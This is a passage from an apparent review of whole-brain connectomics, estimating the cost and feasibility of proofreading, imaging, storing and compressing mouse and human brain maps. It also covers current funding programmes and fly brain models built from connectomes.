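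Repeating the calculation from the other two starting points gives very different savings.

| Starting estimate, person-years | After dividing by 84 | Saved by MoGen | Remaining cost before MoGen, at $70,000 a year | Full-time staff for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,190 | 52 | $83 million | 240 |
| 300,000 | 3,570 | 157 | $250 million | 710 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,900 | 524 | $830 million | 2,400 |

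The dollar cost is less uncertain than the number of person-years. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million, whichever version of the labour estimate is right. The $830 million in the last row assumes the largest number of hours and the higher salary.

A cost of $83–250 million would roughly match Wellcome's price for imaging. The saving would also make staffing manageable. Without it, 300,000 person-years spread over 15 years would need 20,000 full-time people, compared with the 29 proofreaders on the male fly project.

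### Checking the bill against the number of errors

Another way to estimate the labour, without Wellcome's figures, is to multiply the number of errors by the time each one takes to correct. At the error rate that remained with MoGen, a reconstruction of a whole mouse brain would contain about 1.5 billion errors, assuming axons are as dense throughout the brain as in the cortex.

Proofreaders would have about 17 seconds per error if the work took 3,570 person-years, and less than six seconds if it took 1,190. The next table instead calculates the person-years from the time per error.

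| Average time per error | Person-years, calculated | Cost at $70,000 a year | Cost at $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,060 | $74 million | $21 million |
| 17 seconds | 3,590 | $250 million | $72 million |
| 1 minute | 12,700 | $890 million | $250 million |
| 5 minutes | 63,300 | $4.4 billion | $1.3 billion |

Measured times are longer than 17 seconds. Each axon extension in the mouse visual cortex took four to six minutes, and each orphan fragment in the male fly took about two and a half minutes. The female fly took 33 person-years and 2.7 million edits, or about a minute and a half per edit. These times include searching, checking places that turned out to be correct, and rechecking finished neurons.

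Seventeen seconds would be enough only for errors that software had already flagged. To finish in 3,570 person-years, proofreaders would have to get through 280 millimetres of axon an hour. If Macrina's 40 hours covered an axon as long as the longest excitatory one in the visual cortex block, the pace was about half a millimetre an hour. PATHFINDER leaves far fewer errors than the software used in that work, but to go some 600 times faster, proofreaders would still have to skip nearly all the axon between flagged places, and they would miss any error the software had not flagged.

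A minute per error therefore seems a safer figure for planning. Correcting them all would then take about 12,700 person-years, still a 24-fold reduction from 300,000. At $70,000 a year, labour would cost nearly $900 million and would probably be the largest item again. Outsourced at $10 an hour, the labour would cost about as much as imaging.

The number of errors is uncertain too. PATHFINDER's error rate comes from one block of cortex, and nobody yet knows how well it applies to the brainstem, the cerebellum or the bundles of fibres between regions. If the software made 10.5 errors per millimetre everywhere, as RoboEM did in its small test, there would be 21 billion errors. Even at 17 seconds each, correcting them would take about 50,000 person-years and cost $3.5 billion.

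The count also covers only axons. At the cortical density of about a billion synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain would have 500 billion synapses, most of them on dendritic spines. If tracing detached even a tenth of the spine heads, tens of billions of pieces would need reattaching, many times the number of axon errors. Doing that by hand would be far too expensive, so the map will lack those connections unless software can restore them.

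A team could reduce the cost by leaving some errors uncorrected, as the fly projects did. A split near the tip of an axon may lose only a few synapses. If half of the 1.5 billion errors were of this kind, and software could identify them in advance, leaving them uncorrected would halve the labour.

### The computing bill

Computing was a small part of the total when proofreading cost billions. Payne's adaptation of Wellcome's figures lists alignment and segmentation at $400 million a year for two years, or $800 million in total. But the chart's yearly figures may be unreliable, because it lists proofreading at $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14–30 billion, while the stated total is $7–21 billion.

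If the $400 million was the total for both years, computing would cost $400 million rather than $800 million. Proofreading's share of the budget doesn't show which figure is right. With $300 million for imaging and $21 billion for proofreading, an $800 million computing bill would make proofreading 95 percent of the total, which matches Payne's "more than 95%". A $400 million bill would make it nearly 97 percent, close to the share in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*.

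The cost can also be estimated from processor time. Aligning the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex took about 276,000 processor-hours, so aligning five hundred such blocks would take 138 million. Sheridan and colleagues estimated in 2022 that segmenting a whole mouse brain by flood-filling would take 226,000 processor-years. Their own method needs about a hundredth as much. The costs below assume a round price of $1 per processor-hour.

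| Step | Basis | Processor-years | Calculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mouse visual cortex, multiplied by 500 | 16,000 | $140 million |
| Flood-filling | Sheridan and colleagues' 2022 estimate | 226,000 | $2 billion |
| Flood-filling | 2016 count of operations per voxel | 10,500 | $92 million |
| Local shape descriptors | A hundredth of the 2022 flood-filling estimate | 2,300 | $20 million |
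| Affinity network | 2016 count of operations per voxel | 320 | $3 million |

The two flood-filling figures differ by a factor of more than 20. The lower one assumes a single pass at 10-nanometre resolution on processors that sustain 10^14 operations per second. It leaves out repeated runs at different scales and the later joining of fragments. Sheridan and colleagues based their figure on older processors. Newer processors do more work per hour but also cost more to rent, so hourly prices give only a rough comparison between estimates from different years.

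Payne expects methods based on local shape descriptors to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper than in Wellcome's estimate. Alignment would then become the largest computing cost, unless someone finds a cheaper way to do it.

But a budget can't combine the cheapest segmentation with the smallest labour bill, because PATHFINDER's error rate was measured on a flood-filling segmentation. A cheaper first segmentation might leave merges that joining software cannot undo, which people would then have to fix. A billion extra errors at a minute each would add 8,300 person-years, or about $580 million at $70,000 a year, cancelling most of the possible saving on computing.

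PATHFINDER also needs computing that none of the figures above includes. Rieger and colleagues describe scoring a full volume and searching through combinations of joins as their most computationally demanding step, and they ran it with only one classifier for each condition. They don't give its cost for a whole brain. A team that improved its software partway through might want to run everything again.

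### A mouse brain for $1 billion

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses $1 billion as the budget threshold for a mouse connectome, including imaging, computing and correction. That works out to about $14 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons, $2 million per cubic millimetre of tissue, or 50 cents per millimetre of axon.

In the next table, the lower column uses Wellcome's lower figure for imaging, prices the computing for alignment and shape descriptors at $1 per processor-hour, and divides a $7 billion proofreading cost by 84. The higher column uses Wellcome's higher figure for imaging, Payne's $800 million for computing, and a proofreading cost based on one minute per error by proofreaders who cost $70,000 a year.

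| Item | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 million | $300 million |
| Alignment and segmentation | $160 million | $800 million |
| Correction by people | $83 million | $890 million |
| Total | About $440 million | About $2 billion |

A billion dollars is a reasonable target but not a safe budget, because the lower total requires PATHFINDER to deliver its full saving with a segmentation method it hasn't been tested with. Computing is the largest cost on either reading of Payne's figure if corrections average 17 seconds, but labour costs more than computing if they average a minute.

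Neither total includes the cost of developing the methods, sorting neurons into types, repeating work after a failure, or storing the data. Payne warns that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a $1 billion project would have to compress or discard much of its raw data.

The same summary also lists what different budgets might buy, with imaging and reconstructing 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in the band starting at $10 million and a first whole mouse connectome in the band starting at $100 million. Ten cubic millimetres for $10 million would be $1 million per cubic millimetre, and a whole brain at that rate would cost $500 million. To finish one for $100 million, the cost per cubic millimetre would have to be a fifth of that.

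### How fast the cost per neuron has fallen

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Recent larval zebrafish projects have cost roughly $100 per neuron. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* attributes the fall to faster electron microscopes, automated handling of tissue and better image processing.

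The cost per neuron fell 165-fold from 1986 to 2025, halving roughly every five years. A chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows it approaching $1 by 2030. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the cost would have to halve about every nine months, seven times as fast as before. At the old pace, it would reach $14 around 2040.

A trend in cost per neuron across species is hard to interpret because their neurons differ so much in size. At $70,000 per person-year, proofreading the female fly brain cost about $2.3 million, or $17 per neuron. A $1 billion mouse project would have to cover every step, including proofreading, for slightly less than that per neuron, although the average mouse neuron has more than thirty times as much neurite. Cost per millimetre would be a fairer measure of progress. Proofreading alone cost about $15 per millimetre of neurite in the fly, while the mouse budget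 allows 50 cents per millimetre of axon for every step combined.

If a connectome can be produced for $1 per neuron in 2030, it will most likely be of an animal with small neurons. A cheap zebrafish map would be good evidence that imaging and computing had become cheaper, but weaker evidence about the cost of correcting long mammalian axons.

### Estimates that assume no proofreading

Some forecasts are far below $1 billion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites an estimate of $7 million for each mouse connectome made with light microscopes and protein barcodes, after an initial investment of $10 million. The $7 million would be about $14,000 per cubic millimetre, or ten cents per neuron.

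The estimate assumes that barcodes make proofreading a minor cost. It allows for around 50 rounds of imaging to read a barcode of 100 labels. E11's hippocampus pilot read 18 labels in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre and still needed hundreds of corrections.

Even if barcodes left only one error for every 100 millimetres of axon, about 75 times fewer than PATHFINDER left, a map of the mouse brain would still contain 20 million errors. At a minute each, correcting them would take 170 person-years and cost $12 million at $70,000 a year, more than the estimate for the entire map. Segmentation with local shape descriptors would add more than $7 million at a dollar per processor-hour. The estimate for the entire map is better read as a lower limit for what imaging might cost if all the later steps were nearly free.

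Payne's own long-term figure is more cautious. He suggests that each further connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million, once the methods and microscopes exist. The cost of a first map would also include developing them.

### A human brain for $100 billion

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* sets the threshold for a human connectome at $100 billion, or about $1.16 per neuron. At $70,000 a year per person, that would pay for two minutes of work per neuron, with nothing left for microscopes or computers.

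A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the budget allows about $83,000 per cubic millimetre, a twenty-fourth of the mouse figure. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* scales Wellcome's estimate up by volume and gets $20–59 trillion, or up to about two years of US economic output. Most of that is for proofreading. Dividing the total by 84 would still leave $240–700 billion.

Cheaper proofreading alone would not bring the cost of a human connectome down to $100 billion. At Wellcome's prices, imaging a human brain would cost $480–720 billion, and scaling up Payne's figures gives another $1–2 trillion for alignment and segmentation. Imaging, alignment and segmentation would also have to become much cheaper.

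*NeuroAI for AI Safety* nevertheless presents a human connectome for less than $1 billion as possible within ten years. It describes reading a barcode of 125 labels in three rounds of imaging, using five colours at once and spreading the labels over separate spots within each cell. Together with cheaper segmentation and immediate processing of the images, this might bring the cost below $1 million per cubic centimetre. At $1 million, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would cost $1.2 billion, so meeting the goal would require a slightly lower cost per cubic centimetre. No one has yet used such a system to map a cubic millimetre of any brain, and a human brain contains more than a million cubic millimetres.

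## Imaging and storing a whole brain once tracing is cheap

If correcting the tracing became cheap, preparing and imaging the tissue would account for most of the time and risk in a whole-brain project. Researchers can rerun tracing software on the same images as often as they like, but they can stain and cut a brain only once. The project would also need somewhere to store the images.

### Staining a whole brain

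The stain has to travel only half a millimetre from either face to reach the middle of a slice one millimetre thick. A mouse brain has about the volume of a cube 8 millimetres wide, so its centre is roughly 4 millimetres from the surface. Diffusion takes about 64 times as long over eight times the distance, so a step that takes one day in a slice would take about two months in a whole brain.

Osmium also binds to the outer tissue on its way in, so little reaches the centre until the outer layers are saturated. Tissue changes volume as it reacts, and the strain can crack the brain if the outside reacts first. *A Scalable Staining Strategy for Whole-Brain Connectomics* describes ODeCO, a 12-step protocol from Harvard that deals with both problems. The team tracked the chemicals with time-lapse X-ray imaging and tested steps on substitutes for real brains. The protocol carries osmium through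 an entire mouse brain without cracking it and preserves its fine structure.

In 2020, Abbott and colleagues listed uniform osmium staining of a whole mouse brain among the remaining obstacles. It now looks like a much smaller obstacle. A more demanding test would be to compare the error rates when tracing neurons at the centre and near the surface of the same stained brain.

### Cutting the brain and losing a slab

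One tape-collecting machine can cut more than 4,000 sections a day. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* calculates that one machine would take 8.6 years to cut a mouse brain into sections of one square millimetre. Laboratories have reliably cut sections of 3 × 3 millimetres, and at that size one machine would finish in about a year. Cutting speed is therefore unlikely to limit a mouse project, but the brain would produce about 1.4 million of these larger sections, and some will be lost.

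The harm depends on the thickness of the lost piece. Mouse cortex contains at least 4 million millimetres of axon per cubic millimetre. If axons run equally in all directions, the number crossing each square millimetre of a flat cut is half that figure, or about two million, which is two per square micrometre. An axon crossing the gap at 45 degrees shifts sideways by the gap's thickness. The next table shows how many axons on the far side lie within that distance of the expected position.

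| Lost piece | Thickness | Axons within reach on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| One thin section | 40 nm | 0.01 |
| One thick section for ion milling | 1 µm | 6 |
| The thickest sections proposed for ion milling | 10 µm | 630 |
| One slab cut for staining | 1 mm | 6 million |

Tracing software can usually follow axons across one missing thin section. Across a 1-micrometre gap, it has several candidates for each axon, but direction and thickness may still identify the right one. Across 10 micrometres, shape alone would probably not be enough. Protein barcodes might work at that distance, but keeping the risk of a false match below 1 percent would take about 27 labels if each appeared in 22 percent of neurons, as in E11 Bio's pilot. Losing a one-millimetre slab would ruin most of the long-range map. A 95-millimetre axon spread evenly over eight such slabs would lose about 12 millimetres, and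 any part beyond the missing slab would be cut off from the cell body.

Even if nothing is lost, software has to match axons across the cut faces. An axon of that length would cross the faces between one-millimetre slabs about 48 times on average. If 1 percent of the matches were wrong, only 62 percent of these axons would be matched correctly at every face. The percentage would be lower for some neurons, such as those of the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reports that a study of this nucleus found the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse. These matching errors are a strong reason to stain the brain whole and cut it only once, into thin sections.

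### How many electron microscopes

Zanichelli and colleagues base their estimate for a mouse brain on twenty 91-beam microscopes, and E11 Bio (2024), adapting Wellcome's figures, allows five years for imaging. Five years is about 1.58 × 10^8 seconds. At 10 nanometres the brain has 5 × 10^17 voxels, so each of the twenty machines would have to average

5 × 10^17 / (20 × 1.58 × 10^8) ≈ 158 million voxels per second.

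Present 91-beam machines average 100 to 200 million voxels per second over long periods, so the plan is feasible but leaves little margin. It also assumes that each voxel is a 10-nanometre cube. These machines record something closer to 4-nanometre pixels in 30-nanometre sections. At that resolution, the brain has about twice as many voxels, and each machine would need to record about 330 million per second.

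The voxel size may explain why Zanichelli and colleagues give a second estimate, of 40 to 50 microscopes for five years. They scale it up from a project in which two 91-beam machines are due to image 10 cubic millimetres in five years. Simple multiplication gives 100 machines, about twice their estimate. The two numbers would agree if imaging is expected to take only about half of the project's five years.

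Completed work gives a more conservative estimate. The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image the cubic millimetre of human cortex, averaging 67 million voxels per second. At the same speed per beam, a 91-beam machine would image 100 million voxels per second, the bottom of the quoted range.

Transmission microscopes with beam steering may be cheaper. Their builders project that four of them could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. *Comparative prospects* converts this to 0.3 cubic millimetres a month per microscope and estimates that one microscope would take 140 years to image a mouse brain. But the builders' projection works out to only 0.21 cubic millimetres a month per microscope, so one would take about 200 years. Forty could finish in five years, and at $500,000 each they would cost a quarter as much as twenty multi-beam machines at $4 million each.

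| Method | Basis | Years for one microscope | Microscopes for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-beam scanning | Measured on human cortex | 446 | 89 |
| 91-beam scanning, 4 × 4 × 30 nm | Long-run speeds | 165–330 | 33–66 |
| 91-beam scanning, 10 nm cubes | Long-run speeds | 79–158 | 16–32 |
| Transmission with beam steering | Builders' projection | 203 | 41 |
| LICONN, 16-fold expansion | Measured on mouse cortex | 390 | 78 |
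| Axially swept light sheet, 24-fold expansion | Calculated, never tried | 124–231 | 25–46 |
| Lattice light sheet, 4.5-fold expansion | Calculated, never tried | 4.7 | 1 |

### Light sheets and X-rays

The last row of the table shows the most striking result in *Comparative prospects*, which calculates that 333 microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about five days. They would be copies of the microscope that imaged an expanded mouse olfactory bulb in ten days, and the review assumes they would work at the same speed on tissue expanded 4.5-fold. The microscope illuminates the gel with a thin sheet of light and, after imaging each layer, dissolves it with a second, ultraviolet sheet.

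The calculation treats voxel size as resolution, which the review describes as a best case. An ordinary light microscope can resolve about 250 nanometres across the image and 550 in depth. Dividing these limits by 4.5 gives about 56 and 122 nanometres, more than twice as coarse as the LICONN images. At that resolution, the finest axons would often blur together.

A fairer estimate would keep LICONN's 16-fold expansion and its voxels of about 10 × 10 × 26 nanometres. The light-sheet microscope averaged about 700 million voxels per second over its ten days. If it could sustain that rate, one machine would need about nine years to image a mouse brain, so two could finish in five. Any electron microscope project would need far more machines. Higher expansion dilutes the fluorescent dye, though, so exposures may have to be longer, and the brain must be imaged again for each extra round of staining.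 Researchers also lack a reliable way to slice a large expanded brain and rejoin the pieces.

X-rays pass through much thicker tissue than electrons do, so a project would need far fewer cuts, and the tissue survives for other kinds of imaging. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one X-ray method has imaged a block of 300 × 200 × 1,000 micrometres at a resolution better than 100 nanometres. Another has resolved individual synapses at better than 40 nanometres, but only in small samples.

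The fastest X-ray imaging is much coarser. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (ring-shaped particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays), images a cubic millimetre per minute at 0.3 micrometres. Imaging at 10 nanometres would require 27,000 times as many voxels. At the same voxel rate, a cubic millimetre would take 19 days and a mouse brain 26 years on one beamline, or under three years on ten. But finer images need a larger dose of radiation, which damages the tissue, so the rate would probably fall. A project would also need synchrotrons for years, and they are already heavily oversubscribed. One proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it, which would reduce the resolution required.

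### Storing an exabyte

At 10 nanometres and two bytes per voxel, images of a whole mouse brain take up 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte. (Zanichelli and colleagues print the voxel count as 5 × 10^11, but their storage figure matches the correct count of 5 × 10^17.) Abbott and colleagues give the same total, roughly a million terabytes.

The amount of data depends as much on the choice of voxel size and bytes per voxel as on the brain. *Comparative prospects* assumes 18-nanometre voxels and one byte each, which gives 86 petabytes, about a twelfth of an exabyte. It prices hard disks at $11 per terabyte, so the disks for 86 petabytes would cost less than $1 million. Disks for an exabyte would cost $11 million, or $33 million for three copies. Payne's warning of more than $1 billion was for cloud storage, whose price also covers power, staff, replacement disks and fast access. Renting space for an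 exabyte at $20 per terabyte per month, for example, would cost $1.2 billion over five years. A project that owned its disks could probably afford to keep all the data.

Moving the data is easier. An exabyte spread over five years averages 6 gigabytes per second, which ordinary data-centre networks can carry.

### Compressing or discarding the images

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a program, EM-Compressor, that reduces electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming later reconstruction. At 128-fold compression, an exabyte would shrink to about 8 petabytes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested compression ratios from 16 to 1,024 in *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*.

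Their program turns each image into a grid of codes, each chosen from a list of 256, and a second network redraws the image from the grid. Each code stands for a square of 4 × 4 pixels at 16-fold compression and 32 × 32 pixels at 1,024-fold. The human cortex images have 4-nanometre pixels, so the larger square is 128 nanometres wide, which is wider than the thinnest axons.

As compression increases, the redrawn images lose texture long before segmentation gets worse. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect copy, human cortex images scored 0.98 at 16-fold compression, 0.86 at 128-fold and 0.73 at 256-fold, but the segmentation score hardly changed between 16-fold and 256-fold. Synapse detection was 94.1 percent accurate on the original images and 93.9 percent accurate after 512-fold compression.

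The segmentation test covered only single sections, so it doesn't show whether software could follow an axon from one section to the next. A millimetre of axon crosses 25,000 sections, each 40 nanometres thick. If compression caused one extra error in every 10,000 sections, it would add 2.5 errors per millimetre, three times what PATHFINDER leaves in total. The test's reference labels also came from another program instead of people.

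Yang and colleagues found that the network sometimes filled in faint or broken membranes, which prevented some merges. But it might also add membranes that were never there, and nobody could detect the error once the original image was deleted. Their solution for fine structures is to store the whole image at 1,024-fold compression and keep selected regions, such as those around mitochondria, at nearly full quality. A project could also keep regions at nearly full quality where the tracing software had low confidence.

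A more radical option is to delete the images after segmentation and keep only the wiring diagram. For a mouse brain, the diagram would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the space the images do. The brain's 500 billion synapses would need 50 terabytes at 100 bytes each, and its 2,500 kilometres of neurite would need about 40 terabytes if software recorded a 16-byte point every micrometre.

Without the images, nobody can check a doubtful join or retrace the brain with better software later. Zanichelli and colleagues advise keeping enough raw data from the first whole brains to see vesicles and other small structures, because it is still unclear which details an emulation needs. Deleting images is less risky if the sections survive on tape than if an ion beam has milled them away. A sensible compromise for a first brain would be to keep all the image data until the map is finished, then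 keep a moderately compressed copy, and test heavier compression on regions that people have already proofread.

### Where the mouse programmes stand

John Ngai, director of the BRAIN Initiative at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), estimated that scientists would need at least five years before they could start mapping a whole mouse brain (Simons Foundation, 2021). Those five years have passed, and the largest mouse volume published at synaptic resolution is still the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that Princeton University (2025) announced in April 2025.

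The main American programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the NIH launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. Two of the projects each aim to map about 10 cubic millimetres of brain tissue.

Harvard leads the first project, with Google and others, and received a $33 million award. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* describes the plan as a connectome of the hippocampal formation, made with a serial-section method that could later scale up to the whole brain. Google Research contributes computing and analysis without NIH money. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have disrupted the funding in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appeared to be continuing without it. In November 2025, Yang and colleagues at Harvard wrote that the project was imaging an entire hippocampus, about 20 petabytes of data, and moving towards a whole brain. Published figures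 for how much it has imaged since then are hard to find.

The Allen Institute leads the second project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. It targets up to 10 cubic millimetres along the loop that connects the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. This loop is a harder test of long-range tracing than a compact block, because its axons run between distant regions.

In Britain, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* (2024) funds work on flies, other insects, vertebrates and the mouse. The mouse work covers areas below the cortex that process sensation and movement. UKRI, the government's research funder, also lists the project and describes its main purchase as the country's first multi-beam scanning electron microscope. Neither funder's summary includes a target volume. At the long-run speeds above, one such microscope could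 image about 1.5 to 3 cubic millimetres a year.

Money is also going into wider access. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, October 2026) describes Davi Bock's plans to make high-speed electron microscopy available across biology. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly connectome. His plans could produce more trained staff and more machines, but they don't include imaging a mouse brain.

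Ten cubic millimetres in five years would be ten times the volume of the visual cortex block, and a whole brain is 50 times larger again. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* says the programme is expected to take many years.

### Scaling up to a human brain

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain, which is 2,400 times larger than a mouse's, would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel for a decade. Calculating from the long-run speeds of 91-beam machines gives a similar number, between 19,000 and 38,000. Cutting would also be a serious constraint, since 200 machines cutting sections of 3 × 3 millimetres would need more than 11 years to get through the whole brain.

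Expansion microscopy might need fewer machine-years. At LICONN's measured speed, one microscope would take about 940,000 years to scan a human brain. The ExA-SPIM light-sheet microscope (Glaser and Chandrashekar, 2023) records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's rate. At that speed, about 17,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in one year.

That division assumes ExA-SPIM could work at LICONN's level of detail, which it can't at present. Its smallest voxels are 1 × 1 × 2.5 micrometres, so even after 24-fold expansion they would cover 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of the original tissue. The olfactory bulb microscope is a better basis because it sustained 700 million voxels per second with much finer voxels. At that speed, imaging a whole brain at LICONN's voxel size would take about 22,000 microscope-years, so roughly 20,000 microscopes for a year is a reasonable estimate for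 one pass in one colour. Reading barcodes in 12 rounds, as E11's pilot did, would take the same microscopes 12 years.

The number of staff depends mainly on the size of the pieces. If technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes of one cubic millimetre, and each takes an hour and a half to handle, the work takes 900 person-years. LICONN, however, expands slices only 50 micrometres thick. Cutting the brain into pieces of that thickness and one square millimetre in area would produce 24 million pieces and, at the same handling time per piece, 18,000 person-years of work. Pieces of one square centimetre would reduce that to 180 person-years. A project would therefore gain more from learning to expand and handle large, thin slices than from hiring.

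The microscopes would also need operators. If one technician could look after 20 machines, 20,000 machines would need 1,000 technicians on duty at all times, or about 4,200 employees working 40-hour weeks. The gel would take up little space, since a human brain expanded 16-fold in each dimension fills about 5 cubic metres.

At 10 nanometres, the images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (thousands of exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide storage capacity at about 16 zettabytes for 2025. Compressing the images 128-fold would leave 16 to 22 exabytes, which a very large data centre could hold. To image the brain in a year, the microscopes would have to produce about 600 terabits per second, or 5 after compression. Researchers would therefore have to compress the images beside the microscopes as they ran, and would have to trust the compression before seeing the finished map.

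The Allen Institute considers electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because it would produce too much data. It has started on a smaller goal, which is to follow the large myelinated axons at lower resolution with expansion and light-sheet microscopy. Nobody has yet traced a single axon from end to end through the white matter of a human brain.

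## From wiring diagram to working model

Running a finished connectome as a model requires knowing what each synapse does to the receiving neuron and how each neuron responds to its combined input. Modellers have to measure these properties, guess them, or train a computer to find values that work.

### What the map leaves out

Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that two synapses can look alike but behave differently. A synapse's effect depends on its receptors and other proteins, and on the ion channels in the receiving dendrite. Ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, and they largely determine how easily a neuron fires.

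| Missing quantity | What images of dead tissue can give | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a synapse | Synapse count and size | Actual current, delay and reliability |
| Sign (exciting or inhibiting) | A predicted transmitter | Unusual receptors; wrong predictions |
| Ion channels | Cell type, which allows an estimate | Numbers and positions in each neuron |
| Gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) | Some, in very sharp or specially labelled images | Many of them, and their strength |
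| Neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) | Some receptors, with molecular labels | Their levels at any given moment |
| Rules of learning | Almost nothing | How activity changes each synapse |

Software can often predict a synapse's neurotransmitter from electron microscope images. Kording and colleagues write that, for some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial fraction of the variation in strength, though not all of it.

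Mislabeling an inhibitory cell as excitatory can matter a great deal. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes two large cells called APL in the female fly's brain-and-cord map. In a living fly, these cells inhibit the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. The software predicted that the APL cells use an excitatory transmitter. They make 22,926 synapses onto the Kenyon cells, so a model that follows the prediction excites neurons it should inhibit.

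Even the synapse counts depend on the detection software. In the same map, a Kenyon cell has an average of 36.6 outgoing connections, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The Berkeley model that responded to simulated sugar is a good test of how far wiring goes, because its makers adjusted so little. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave all 127,400 neurons identical properties and took the connections from the female fly brain. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, whose voltage rises with excitatory input, leaks back towards its resting level, and triggers a spike if it reaches a threshold. The equations are

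τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g and τₛ dg/dt = −g,

where v is the voltage, v₀ is the resting level of −52 millivolts, and g is the recent synaptic input. The time constants τₘ and τₛ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. A spike from another neuron changes g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards for an excitatory neuron and downwards for an inhibitory one. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

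For example, a spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 millivolts to g. Because g fades quickly, the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike can cause that only through a connection of at least about 162 synapses, so most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

The team adjusted only one number, the 0.275. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but it also depends on the wiring. MN9 fired in every simulation with the true connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled them.

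A stricter test used 106 cell types in the feeding region. The model predicted that stimulating 11 of them would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those 11 made the proboscis extend in live flies. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also caused extension. Overall, 95 percent of the predictions were correct, but always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87 percent because only 14 types had any, so the 10 correct predictions out of 11 are the better evidence.

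The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons, Ir94e, would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In a separate circuit, simulated touch on the antennae activated the small group of neurons that drives antennal grooming. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, overall, 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct.

Some of the model's failures can be explained. A cell type called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, but the model did not predict this. Phantom inhibits a second neuron that itself inhibits the feeding pathway, so in a live fly it probably frees the pathway from that inhibition. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also failed to predict the role of another type, Usnea. When the team blocked the processing of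 neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) in Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if those cells were silent, so the cells probably depend on neuropeptide signalling, which the model lacks.

### Training the missing values

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues used a computer to search for the unknown values in a model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The model had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. Because the fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit many times, the team combined several partial maps into one template and tiled it across 721 columns. Cells of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 free parameters instead of more than a million.

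The team then trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement in film clips, without using any recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times and compared the results with 26 earlier studies of real neurons. The typical trained model correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to brightening or dimming light for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also identified T4 and T5, the fly's well-known motion detectors.

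Tests with parts of the model removed show what the wiring and the training each contribute. Models with the full wiring but random parameters still predicted the bright-or-dim preferences well, but did poorly on the direction of motion. Trained models that included only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly. Accurate predictions of motion needed both the detailed wiring and a correct idea of what the circuit is for.

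That second requirement limits the method. Kording and colleagues note that a different task may need different parameters. Motion detection is easy to specify as a task, but nobody can specify the tasks of most mouse brain regions.

### An untrained model in a body

Minnick and colleagues kept Shiu's parameters and applied them to a 172,433-unit map that includes the nerve cord. They wrote down in advance how they would score 15 pathways whose function experiments had already established. For each pathway, they ran a control network in which every neuron kept its number of connections and their signs but had different partners. Seven pathways passed, including those for sugar, bitter taste and part of the escape response. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied about 2 percent or more of its target's input synapses.

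The failures show that the model lacked gap junctions and background activity. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers a fly's escape jump, but in the map it has only 13 chemical synapses onto the jump muscle's motor neuron. Real flies also have gap junctions there. When the team added a connection equivalent to 208 synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired once for every giant fibre spike. Steering neurons failed because they turn a fly partly by reducing activity in the legs on one side, and the simulated network was silent, so there was no activity to reduce.

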